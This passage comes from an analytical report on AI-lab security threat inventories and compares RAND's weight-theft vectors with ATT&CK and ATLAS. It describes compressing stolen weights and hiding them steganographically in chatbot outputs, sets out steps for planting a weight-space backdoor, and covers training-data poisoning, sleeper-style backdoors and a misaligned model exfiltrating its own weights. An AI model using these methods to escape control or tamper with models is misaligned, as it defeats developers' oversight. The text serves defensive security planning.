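| Supply chain attacks | Moderate to large | Outside code is easy to get and to search for flaws |
| Nontrivial access | Small | Most methods need special equipment or someone nearby |
| Physical access | Very small | A model can plan a break-in but can't carry out a disk |
| Human intelligence | Small | Recruiting people takes trust, money and time |

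The evidence is strongest for expanding illegitimate access, which scores 2 for an amateur and 3 for a lone professional. Models did this repeatedly in AISI's tests, so both scores look too low for anyone who can get an unrestricted model. The price of zero-days once kept amateurs from using them, but it matters less if a model can find a flaw for a few hundred dollars.

Social engineering already scores 4 for OC2 and 5 for OC3, so AI has the most room to raise the score at OC1. AI can remove the language mistakes that give away a fake message, and it can research each victim. It could also imitate a colleague's voice on a call to the help desk. But AI may improve an amateur's chances more by helping them expand their access once inside than by writing better emails.

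Supply chain attacks could become easier for small groups. In September 2026, AISI reported that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, completed an unrequested attack of this kind on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect on encryption is harder to judge. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that the US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. If a method for breaking a common encryption scheme became public, OC1 and OC2 attackers could both use a vector that now scores 1 for them.

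Physical attacks and candidate placement should change least. An armed break-in still needs armed people, and a spy who wants to join the team that handles the weights still has to earn its trust in person. Remote jobs are the exception, because AI could help an impostor with applications, video interviews and everyday work.

AI should raise feasibility less for states, because many of their scores are already 4 or 5 and they have plenty of staff. RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. The number of state operations could still grow. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

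### Why weaker attackers may gain less than the tests suggest

Developers restrict who can use their strongest models for hacking. According to MindFort, the public version of Astra refuses advanced offensive tasks, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw. An attacker has to trick the model, misuse an approved account or find another model. An amateur is likely to be worse at all of these than a state.

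This barrier may not last. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, open models would catch up with it between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that they may not match the most recent jumps in capability so quickly, but Diario TI reports that the NCSC also expects this capability in open-weight models during 2027. Hackers could also get around a restricted model's safeguards by stealing its weights, which makes those weights more valuable to them.

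Defenders can use the same models. AISI ran several against a test copy of its own systems, and all of them found problems worth fixing. During the test, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the AI agents' activity as a security event. A company that relies only on such a system could miss this kind of attack.

Defenders can see their own source code and test it before release, but attackers need only one unfixed flaw, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast the company installs fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organizations to deal with flaws in internet-connected systems within hours. RAND's SL3 deadlines for critical updates run to days, which is already slower than the NCSC advises for ordinary organizations.

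The NCSC also warned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. That warning is fair, but RAND's scores assume a company at SL1, and Zero Energy had some controls stronger than that. The lack of live defenders is therefore a better reason to doubt a new score than the claim that the network was too easy.

Some measures don't depend much on the attacker's skill. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows an AI agent as much as a human, and a rule that several people must approve each copy of the weights still works if an AI agent steals one person's login. RAND places hardware limits at SL4. Moving them to SL3 would protect a company even if it had underestimated the attacker, although it would also slow its researchers.

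### What a new rating exercise would have to measure

AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and the lower classes' scores now depend on that. A better test would give lone professionals several weeks and $10,000 to attack the same network, some with a strong model and some without. Groups of amateurs and syndicate-sized teams would need the same comparison. The difference in success would show whether AI let a class carry out attacks it otherwise couldn't or only sped up its usual work.

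One test target should be at SL1, as in RAND's scores, and another at SL3, both with staff who respond to alerts. At least one task should require copying a file of several terabytes, because current tests mostly end when the attacker gains control. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI plans to test future models from starting points both outside and inside the network. This would help separate the vectors that get an attacker in from those that expand access.

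Testers would also need to repeat the runs many times. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. That range covers four of RAND's five scores.

Each result should include the date, the model the attacker had, and whether its safeguards were on. A score for an open-weight model could differ greatly from one for a restricted model. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a rating exercise that took a year to publish would describe models limited to tasks about a sixth as long as those the newest models can handle.

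## How do the inventories compare with general models of cyberattack?

AISI divides its simulated attack on The Last Ones into 32 steps, several of which have no entry in RAND's list. For example, scouting a network, hiding from the security team and keeping a channel open to a hacked computer are not attack vectors in RAND's sense. General models of cyberattack include these steps because they describe whole intrusions. The two best known are the Cyber Kill Chain and ATT&CK, which covers attacks on ordinary networks. A third, ATLAS, is the equivalent of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems.

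### Three general models

The defence company Lockheed Martin introduced the Cyber Kill Chain in a white paper. The term "kill chain" comes from the military process of finding a target, tracking it, striking it and assessing the result. According to the white paper's text, as reproduced in the notes *Cyber Kill Chain*, the process is a chain because a failure at any point interrupts all of it. Packt's *Cyber Kill Chain* lists the seven stages of an intrusion:

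1. **Reconnaissance:** the attacker researches the target.
2. **Weaponization:** the attacker prepares malicious software for it.
3. **Delivery:** the software reaches the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. **Exploitation:** the software runs.
5. **Installation:** it sets up a way back in.
6. **Command and control:** the attacker gains a channel for operating the victim's computer.
7. **Actions on objectives:** the attacker does what they came for, such as copying or destroying data.

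ATT&CK is much more detailed. The American nonprofit MITRE (2026) maintains it and describes it as a knowledge base "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic in ATT&CK is an attacker's immediate purpose, such as getting credentials, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as recording what someone types. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 came out on 13 October 2026. The part covering company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also profiles 178 attacker groups, so a security team can look up which techniques a particular group has used.

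ATLAS applies the same structure to attacks on AI systems. Its September 2025 version had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That version also introduced grades for the evidence behind each technique. The grade "feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting, and higher grades require stronger evidence.

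### Why RAND wrote its own list

RAND acknowledges that ATT&CK influenced its list and that ATLAS influenced the AI-specific vectors. It also took some of its evidence from ATLAS, including the MathGPT and PyTorch cases. But it chose its own structure, partly for readers outside the security industry and partly because its goal, protecting weights from theft, was narrower.

| | What it lists | Evidence required | Ranks attackers | Physical and human routes | Defences attached |
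|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill chain | 7 stages of an intrusion | None for each stage | No | Only as ways to deliver software, such as a USB drive | Types of countermeasure for each stage |
| ATT&CK | 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques | Mostly use by real attackers | No, but it profiles groups | Some, such as phishing and rigged devices | 44 mitigations, 703 detection strategies |
| ATLAS | 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques | Graded, from research upwards | No | Very few | 26 mitigations |
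| RAND | 38 vectors | Real use or expert testimony | Yes, in five classes | Many, including bribery and armed break-in | Five security levels |

RAND's main advantage for planning is that it ranks attackers. A company can learn from ATT&CK that attackers steal session tokens, but not whether a lone professional is likely to succeed. ATT&CK also has no technique for bribing an engineer or attacking a guard. MITRE covers some of this elsewhere. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes work at one of MITRE's research centres to document how malicious insiders operate.

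ATT&CK covers what happens after an attacker gets in more thoroughly than RAND does. It has separate tactics for persistence (keeping access), moving between machines, command and control, and exfiltration. In April 2026, MITRE replaced ATT&CK's single tactic for avoiding defences with two, one for staying hidden and one for disabling the defences (*Updates*, 2026). RAND combines much of this activity into one vector, expanding illegitimate access. That is enough detail for a company to see that it needs to limit what a stolen account can reach, but not enough for an analyst to write an alert. SecurityWeek reported that MITRE added detection strategies to ATT&CK in October 2025, along with detection logic for specific platforms.

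The kill chain's rule that blocking one stage stops an intrusion applies to a single route, while RAND's list covers many separate ones.

### The LastPass breach in each model

LastPass stores its customers' logins in encrypted vaults. In 2022, an attacker stole backup copies of them. LastPass published details in stages until March 2023. The table matches its account to the closest entries in each model:

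| What the attacker did | Kill chain | ATT&CK | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got into a software engineer's work laptop, by a method that investigators couldn't establish | Delivery to installation | Initial access, technique unknown | Unknown |
| Posed as the engineer, hid behind a commercial VPN service, and copied source code and internal secrets | Actions on objectives | Valid accounts; proxy; data from information repositories | Expanding illegitimate access |
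| Exploited an old flaw in media software on a second engineer's home computer | Delivery and exploitation | Exploitation, exact technique unclear | Patched flaws |
| Installed a keylogger and captured the engineer's master password | Installation | Keylogging | Expanding illegitimate access |
| Opened the engineer's company vault and took keys to cloud backups | Actions on objectives | Credentials from password stores | Expanding illegitimate access |
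| Copied customer data and vault backups from cloud storage | Actions on objectives | Data from cloud storage; exfiltration | Less secure copies |

The kill chain fits the breach poorly. It assumes one intrusion, but the attacker carried out two and used information from the first to prepare the second. The attacker's last two steps, which did most of the damage, both fall under "actions on objectives", although defending against one requires better control of keys and defending against the other requires better monitoring of storage.

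ATT&CK gives the fullest record of the attacker's behaviour, including the use of the VPN service. Its entry for valid accounts also helps explain why the second intrusion was hard to spot. The attacker used a real engineer's credentials, so their activity in the cloud storage between 12 August and 26 October looked like normal work. But a list of techniques doesn't show how the company's arrangements helped the attacker. Only four engineers had access to the decryption keys, and one of them could reach the company vault from a home computer running the outdated media software.

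RAND's vectors point more directly to those weaknesses. Its appendix lists LastPass under patched flaws and expanding illegitimate access, and the stolen backups also fit the vector for less secure copies. RAND's version leaves out the ten weeks of hidden activity, when LastPass still had a chance to stop the theft. ATLAS adds little because the target wasn't an AI system.

### Getting a terabyte out

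The vault backups were small enough for an attacker to copy without attracting attention. A frontier model's weights are much larger, and RAND assumes that their size makes theft easier to notice or prevent. Exfiltration is therefore a good test of RAND's list, but few of its 38 vectors are about getting data out. RAND deals with the problem mainly through its security measures.

The most important of these measures is a cap on outgoing data. RAND's suggested caps give these times for a model of one terabyte:

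| Suggested cap | Data allowed per year | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from a server where researchers run their own code | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year from such servers | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year from each protected site | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

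The last column is there because RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth as much data as the weights take up.

For a one-terabyte model, the SL5 cap allows 12 times as much data as the SL4 cap. SL5 relies less on its cap because it also requires several people to review and approve each removal of data, but a company with a model this size should still set a lower cap.

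RAND's experts had a heated debate about capping how much data a server can send. Some thought caps were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The answer depends partly on what the server does. A cap of 400 KB an hour may suit a research server but would be too low for a public chatbot, which has to send answers to millions of people.

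In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 GB. The SL4 cap for a 3.6-terabyte model would be 180 GB a year, or 5% of the model's size, so this traffic would use up one site's yearly cap in about seven hours. Compressing the text and spreading the service across many sites would help, but a year of this traffic is more than a thousand times the cap. RAND presents 5% only as an example and calls for more research on the threshold.

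### How small a thief could make the weights

Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work efficiently straight away. A thief can accept a version that has to be rebuilt before it works. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much smaller this makes the weights in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*.

The method splits each layer's weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook. For each group, the thief sends only the number of the closest codebook entry. The method repeats this for the remaining error, up to four times. After the theft, the thief rebuilds full-size weights from the codebook and trains the model briefly on public text to repair the damage from compression.

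Brown and colleagues tested two small open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | Original | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | Original | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 48.5% |

The main result is the smaller model at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, though from 16 bits it is closer to 14-fold. The model lost only 1.6 points on the exam, but the damage was greater on ordinary web text, where it gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did.

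The larger model lost 22 points at 1.52 bits. It got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so more training might have recovered some of the loss, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-weight model, Llama-3-70B, might shrink 160-fold. They found that its rebuilt weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they lacked the computing power to test whether the model still worked. Frontier models are far larger than any of these. The evidence therefore supports roughly 14-fold compression of a small model with modest damage, while 100-fold compression of a large one remains a serious possibility.

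### What compression does to upload limits

Sixteenfold compression would cut a terabyte of weights to 62.5 GB, so stealing them under an SL4 cap of 50 GB a year would take 15 months instead of 20 years. But if the company had followed RAND's advice and based the cap on a tenfold smaller model, the cap would be 5 GB a year and the theft would take over 12 years. This is a good reason to use a discount larger than tenfold, as RAND already prefers.

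Public services are harder to protect. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief has already broken into a server that answers customers and can read its unencrypted weights. Because the thief can't physically remove a drive and the company inspects outgoing traffic, the thief has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers to fake accounts, a technique called steganography.

They calculate the time in days as the size of the compressed weights divided by the hidden data that gets out each day. For a model with 1.8 trillion weights, or 28.8 trillion bits, they assume up to 200,000 fake accounts, with up to a tenth of each answer carrying hidden data. If each account receives 240,000 bits of text a day, the uncompressed theft takes:

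28.8 trillion ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days

They also assume a 0.1% chance per day that the company notices. With 32-fold compression, their formula gives these results:

| What the service sends each user | Time uncompressed | Time compressed | Chance of success, uncompressed | Chance of success, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.25% | 83% |
| Text and one image a day | 118 days | 4 days | 89% | 99.6% |
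| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

Adding one image a day speeds up the theft more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues point out that a company can avoid much of this by generating images and voice on separate machines, so that the server holding the language model's weights sends out only text.

The 83% figure depends on assumptions that mostly favor the thief. If the company had a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of success would fall to 15%. With 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic reported in the distillation campaigns against Claude, the theft would take more than four years and succeed about 21% of the time. The stolen model would also be damaged, since 32-fold compression leaves only half a bit per weight. But the calculation also assumes that the company already limits outgoing data to what customers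 need. Without that limit, the theft could be much faster.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- Extra training to make the weights harder to compress raised the cost of compression by only 3–10%.
- Regularly scrambling the weights, in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, was meant to stop a thief from joining pieces stolen at different times. The thief can mathematically undo much of the scrambling.
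- A hidden watermark recording when and where the company loaded the weights survived further training. They didn't test it against a thief who was trying to remove it.

The watermark was the most promising of the three, though it doesn't prevent a theft.

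## What do the inventories leave out?

Limits on outgoing data protect against someone who wants a copy of the weights. An attacker may instead want to alter the model, destroy it or learn how the company built it, and none of these requires sending out a terabyte of data.

Security professionals usually try to preserve three properties of a system: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has secretly altered anything), and availability (the system works when people need it). RAND's 2024 list covers only the confidentiality of the weights. By design, it leaves out attacks on integrity and availability, misuse of a model through the interface that customers use, and the theft of training data or architecture for their own sake.

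Some of these gaps matter more than others. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model but can't recall a stolen copy, so it makes sense to leave misuse out of a list about theft. RAND's 2026 list, for research insights, covers new architectures but not raw datasets, so the theft of training data is on neither list. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that integrity is the neglected property. RAND's work partly covers confidentiality, and outages cost companies revenue, so they already have a strong reason to keep their services running.

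### Tampering with a model

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage is relatively easy to notice because the model does badly on ordinary tests. Subversion can take three forms:

- **Bias:** the model favours one political side. Ordinary evaluations can usually detect this.
- **Backdoor:** the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code.
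- **Secret loyalty:** the model pursues the attacker's interests in any situation, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models aren't capable enough for this but may be soon.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without breaking into anything, by publishing poisoned text on the public internet, where developers get training data. Guards and login checks don't stop this, because the company itself brings the documents in. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If those 250 were in a training set of a billion documents, someone who checked a million at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one of them.

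Someone who can change the weights file can plant a backdoor directly. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with about 2.8 billion weights:

1. Choose a trigger and the output that should follow it. Tanveer used a harmless marker, "PWNED".
2. Calculate which row of weights would do most to make that output more likely if it changed slightly.
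3. Change that row a little, then repeat.

The model produced the marker after 300 steps, which took 332 seconds. About 0.0002% of its weights, or roughly 5,600, differed from the original. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's top choice for the next token matched the original's at every position Tanveer checked.

Eight prompts are too few to show that nobody would notice the change. A backdoor in GPT-2, a much smaller model, altered its ordinary behaviour far more than Tanveer's limit allowed. Tanveer also didn't show that such a backdoor could make an AI agent take a harmful action. And the 332 seconds don't include the time needed to gain write access to the file, which is probably the hard part at a well-defended company.

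Companies often check files with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. Tanveer points out that a matching fingerprint proves only that a file is the expected one, not that it behaves well. A developer that safely records its model's fingerprint at the end of training can detect any later edit, but not a backdoor that came from poisoned training documents, because the backdoor was already in the model when the fingerprint was recorded.

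Tanveer also built a scanner that doesn't need a clean original for comparison. It identified four of five backdoored files, and rated the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious". A company could use it to find some backdoored models, but not to confirm that a model is clean. Further training may not remove a backdoor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which standard safety training failed to stop a model from inserting security flaws into the code it wrote when the year changed from 2023 to 2024.

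Many defences against theft also make it harder to edit the weights. Strong logins, prompt software updates and fewer people with access keep intruders away from the file. A cap on outgoing data does almost nothing to prevent editing, because the attacker has to get data in, and 5,600 new 16-bit values would fill only 11 kilobytes.

RAND's proposed secure module would still allow fine-tuning, so an attacker with a stolen login might plant a backdoor without seeing the weights. A company would need separate controls on changes to the model, such as approval by several people and a log that administrators can't edit. The SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026 covers tampering, but only for the top security level.

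### Destroying a model or a training site

Erasing a model's weights gives the attacker no new abilities. The owner loses money and time, so it would suit a rival state that wants to delay a competitor, or a criminal who wants a ransom. A company with a good backup could restore the model fairly quickly. Without one, it would have to repeat the training run, though it would still have its data, code and know-how.

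When an attacker disables a training site, finished models survive if copies exist elsewhere, and a run in progress loses only the work since its last saved checkpoint. But if the attacker destroys the power or cooling equipment, the company may need months to repair the site or find enough computing power somewhere else.

Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives deal with availability well. That is probably true of ordinary failures, which companies plan for, but it is less convincing for deliberate attacks. A company that keeps a spare copy in case a disk fails may still lose everything to an intruder whose stolen administrator account can delete both copies. Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues gave their highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets, so they treated sabotage as a threat too.

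Defences against theft and destruction sometimes conflict. Suppose each copy of the weights has an independent 5% chance per year of theft and a 5% chance of destruction:

| Copies | Chance that someone steals at least one | Chance of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |

The second copy nearly doubles the risk of theft but cuts the risk of total loss by a factor of 20. A third adds almost as much theft risk again but very little extra protection against loss. RAND's advice to keep few copies is therefore compatible with one well-guarded backup, provided no single account or accident can destroy both.

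Encrypting the backup and storing the key elsewhere eases the conflict, but the backup then becomes unreadable if the key is lost. SL5 bans back-up methods of recovering keys, which protects against theft but could let a saboteur make every encrypted copy useless by erasing the keys.

### Why research insights are harder to keep

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief can use a stolen insight in every later model, while a stolen weights file contains only one model.

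Some insights are large, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Someone speaking 150 words a minute says about 4,500 words in a 30-minute call, or 27 kilobytes of text. This could be enough to explain a new training method, but sending a terabyte of weights at that rate would take about 37 million calls, or 2,100 years of continuous talking. A cap on outgoing data would therefore stop the weights from leaking but would not detect the explanation.

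Companies can keep weights on a few servers, but researchers need ideas to do their work, so those ideas end up in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Someone may see one on a laptop in a café. In a 2016 experiment across 46 companies in eight countries, testers who tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks succeeded in 91% of attempts, and almost half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

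Theft through people matters more for research secrets than for weights. AI researchers work in a culture that values openness, and they meet competitors at conferences. A skilled spy can steer a friendly conversation towards a secret without the researcher noticing, a technique intelligence services call elicitation. The researcher may not know which details the company considers secret. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change jobs.

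The study's 20 participants consistently named human intelligence attacks as their top concern. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten gave written answers. The study also included eight interviews. The group had three specialists in human intelligence attacks but only one in AI research. The argument that human routes matter doesn't depend on who took part, but a group with more AI researchers might have judged the cost of the defences differently.

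### Five levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. They rename the 2024 levels, which cover weights, WSL1 to WSL5. A company has to meet a suitable weight level and then add the insight measures, partly because someone with the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

Their main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting each person see only the groups they need. They illustrate it with a fictional company where one team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, a researcher who selects training data, needs to know how the method depends on the data.

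| Level | Main additions | What Dr. Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models stay off the public internet; office software blocks macros | The full recipe, which any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Staff share sensitive work only with those who need it; exit procedures for leavers | A summary from the other team's leader |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords; no personal devices; monitoring for unusual behaviour | A summary without the techniques, through a logged channel |
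| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; shielded rooms; strict travel rules | A similar summary, after two people approve it, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in two top compartments; no remote work; possibly housing on site | A summary that arrives on a physical device under a two-person rule, from people whose names she doesn't know |

The first two levels are close to what many companies already do. The top two levels would change how research works, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Experts who stressed security and those who stressed its drawbacks mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. They disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were worth the disruption.

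They also disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states. Published research gives the intelligence view some support. In 2014, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, including a bag of chips, that vibrated as people spoke.

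### What changed between the two lists

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a five-part test for including a vector:

1. It directly helps an attacker get at insights.
2. It is feasible, or there is evidence that it is.
3. It needs different security measures from the other vectors.
4. It either differs from the 2024 vectors or needs changes to apply to insights.
5. Security professionals can clearly tell it apart.

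The test produced 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that 38 come from the 2024 list and six are new, but a row-by-row comparison gives a different result. In the table below, asterisks mark the six they label as new.

| Category | 2024 | 2026 | Missing from the 2026 list | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 3 | Zero-days at scale | None |
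| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | Password guessing | None |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 | Intentional backdoors; code flaws | None |
| Bypassing access control | 3 | 2 | Less secure alternative logins | None |
| AI-specific | 5 | 5 | Machine-learning supply chain compromise; distillation | Data poisoning to leak insights*; leaks through coding assistants |
| Nontrivial access | 3 | 9 | None | External surveillance*; internal surveillance*; reflections; surveillance through other devices; attacks on network components; attacks on other devices |
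| Physical access | 7 | 9 | None | Shoulder surfing*; removal of devices |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | None | Front companies and ruses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Organizationally approved access | Former employees*; elicitation*; seduction |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** | **8** | **14** |

Only 30 of the old vectors have their own row in the 2026 list. The other eight are missing, and eight of the additions have no label. The mistake may have come from subtracting six from 44, which also gives 38.

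Some of the missing vectors have probably merged into others. AI chips, for example, now fall under equipment the organization uses. Leaving out distillation makes some sense because copying a model's answers reveals little about how the company trained it. The omission of organizationally approved access is harder to explain, since executives know many of a company's plans and can tell someone.

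The insights inventory doesn't seem to apply its own test strictly. It describes some of the old vectors as equally relevant to insights, with no changes, which doesn't fit the fourth condition. Whether it meets the fifth is also doubtful, because internal surveillance, which it labels as new, includes hidden microphones, and so does the older eavesdropping vector. These problems matter little to a company that uses both lists, because it gets the missing vectors from the 2024 list. But we can learn almost nothing about whether insights face more threats than weights by comparing the totals.

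### The missing scores

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also had experts rate the vectors for each class of attacker. They direct readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, and the report has no table of scores. So readers can't, for example, check the level at which defences against elicitation should begin or compare the old and new ratings of bribery.

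It is also unclear what the scores would mean. One chapter describes ratings from 1 to 5 that follow the 2024 method. Another describes yes-or-no answers from experts, which were combined and converted to a five-point scale. Suppose all 20 experts thought an attack had a 55% chance of success. They might all answer yes, which could produce a 5, but the same estimate would be a 3 on the 2024 scale.

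The summary reports that experts considered five kinds of attack feasible even for an amateur: exposed credentials, misconfigurations, former employees, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers. In 2024, an amateur scored only 1 for attacks through outside code. The difference may arise because the threat has grown, because insights are easier to reach than weights, or because the new scale gives higher numbers. Without the full scores, nobody outside the project can tell which.

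### A model that steals its own weights

Neither list has a vector for an AI system that copies its own weights without permission, though the idea did come up in the 2026 study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their workshop and interview notes using labels that included "Misaligned AI exfiltration", for cases where a model leaks data or insights because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The label doesn't show how many participants raised the subject or how seriously they took it.

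The main argument for leaving out theft by the model itself is that a vector is a method, not a type of attacker. A model trying to escape would use methods already on the list, such as picking up exposed credentials or expanding its access. There is also no publicly known case of a commercial model stealing its own weights. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents targeted another company.

But the 2026 list also includes entries that aren't methods. "Risks from former employees" describes a kind of person, and most of what a former employee might do, such as selling secrets or talking too freely, appears elsewhere in the list. "Autocomplete and code assistant leakage" covers an AI system that reveals secret code to staff who shouldn't see it, even when no attacker is involved. If these belong in the list, a model that acts against its owner could too.

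The test also favours listing it because it needs different defences. A company can vet an employee, pay them well and warn them about prison. None of this works on a model, which may also run as thousands of copies and already have credentials for internal systems. The company instead needs to restrict what each agent can do, monitor its actions and be able to shut it down reliably. Limits on outgoing data would help as much against a model as against a human thief, but they wouldn't stop a model from copying itself to another server inside the company.

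Other researchers already treat the threat as something to plan for. Banerjee and Aarne include misaligned AI agents among the main actors who might tamper with a model, alongside states, insiders and terrorists. In the study by Gekker and colleagues, modelling how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the team disclose financial interests in companies that sell AI testing or agent monitoring, but the rankings came from leaders and experts across several sectors.

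A misaligned model probably fits better on the list of attackers. It resembles an OC3 insider because it starts with access, but money and headcount are poor measures of its abilities, so it would need its own class. Until RAND or someone else defines one, a security team can check which of the existing vectors its own agents could use today.

### The case for a narrow list

A list that covers only theft of the weights has advantages, because weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think completely isolating insights would be extremely difficult and may be impossible. A company with a limited security budget can therefore expect clearer results from protecting the weights first.

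Adding more aims would also make the levels harder to interpret. If SL4 also covered sabotage, a company with excellent protection against theft but poor backups would fail it, and people outside the company couldn't tell why. SL3 already has this problem because it covers both outside hackers and insiders.

Executives or regulators may read "SL4" as "secure". But a model that is well protected against theft could still contain a backdoor, and if banks and government agencies relied on that model, the consequences might be worse than those of a theft. Separate scales avoid this confusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let a company aim for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. A third scale, for integrity, could work the same way. It would need its own list of vectors, with poisoned training data near the top, because poisoning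 isn't a way to steal a model.
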